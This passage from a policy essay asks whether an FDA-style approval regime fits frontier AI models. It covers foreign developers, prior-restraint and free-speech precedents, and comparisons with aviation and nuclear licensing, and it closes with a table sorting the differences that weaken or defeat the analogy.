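Al-Qareh also worries that only large companies could afford approval, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises the same concern. Drug approval has this problem too, though the FDA reduces it by waiving the fee for many small companies' first applications. An AI law that covered only the largest training runs would exempt most start-ups, but a start-up that wanted to become a frontier developer would still face the full cost.

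### Foreign developers

A foreign company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug in the United States, and officials can stop unapproved pills at the border. The government could also bar a foreign AI developer from selling to Americans, but the ban would protect them much less. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack an American hospital, and Americans could download the weights if the developer published them.

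Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs. They worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. But they note that European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and later moved towards it, so strict rules can spread. That shift took decades, which would be a long time to wait for countries to align their AI rules.

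Refusing to approve a model may still help without an agreement. If foreign developers are six months behind, blocking an American model delays the danger by about six months. Defenders can use that time to repair their software, especially if the regulator lets vetted defenders use the blocked model. But if an equally dangerous foreign model is already free to download, blocking the American one achieves very little.

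### The free-speech objection

Unlike a drug, a language model produces text. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that making such a tool wait for approval sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are very suspicious of such bans.

In the closest precedent, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that the government couldn't require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program's source code online. The court stressed that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding. Nobody reads a model's weights as programmers read source code, so the precedent fits AI models less well. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a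 program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did.

Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech, or whose speech they would be. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A law requiring tests of whether a model can break into computer networks would probably have a better chance in court than one requiring tests for misinformation or bias, since judging misinformation means judging what the model says.

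The Constitution may also affect whether the developer or the government has the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system, holding that a censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there. If that rule applied to AI models, Hinton's demand that developers convince the regulator would be hard to defend, while Anthropic's bill, which requires the government to persuade a judge, would probably survive. But the Court has been more lenient towards permits that don't depend on what anyone says, so a test of hacking ability might be exempt.

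### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation is a better comparison for AI than drugs are in two ways. A crash can kill people on the ground who did not choose to fly, and the FAA routinely writes "special conditions" for new aircraft with features that existing rules don't cover. The Airbus A380 had 32, according to *Certified Safe*. But engineers can calculate what load will break a wing, and nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how an AI model will behave.

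Aviation also shows how a regulator can approve an update without fully reviewing it. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful, and the FAA did not fully reassess it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

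Nuclear licensing is a better model than drug approval for preventing harm before a product is sold. The operators of most American reactors needed one permit to build them and another licence to run them, and regulators guard against theft and sabotage whether or not the plant sells any electricity. Nuclear licensing is a worse model for open-weight AI, because people can download the weights, while a reactor is very hard to build in secret. It is also worse on speed, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about three and a half years to complete its technical review of one small reactor design from NuScale.

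### Which failures defeat the analogy?

A difference between drugs and AI models defeats the analogy if it removes the reason for requiring approval and no redesign of the regime would restore that reason. Most of the differences don't meet both conditions.

| Effect on the analogy | Differences |
|---|---|
| Also hold for drugs | Some harms appear only after wide use; companies can falsify tests; people misuse products in unexpected ways; large companies can bear the cost more easily |
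| Change the design | Updates and fine-tuning; harm during development; harm to bystanders; short product lives; free speech; domestic release of open weights |
| Defeat it for some harms | Effects of how society adapts; abilities that people can already get from a free foreign model |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Tests of dangerous capabilities partly make up for the missing indicators. Enforcement is still a design problem only because so few companies can train a frontier model. If training becomes as cheap as *Certified Safe* suggests, the difficulty of enforcement could also make the comparison with drugs fail.
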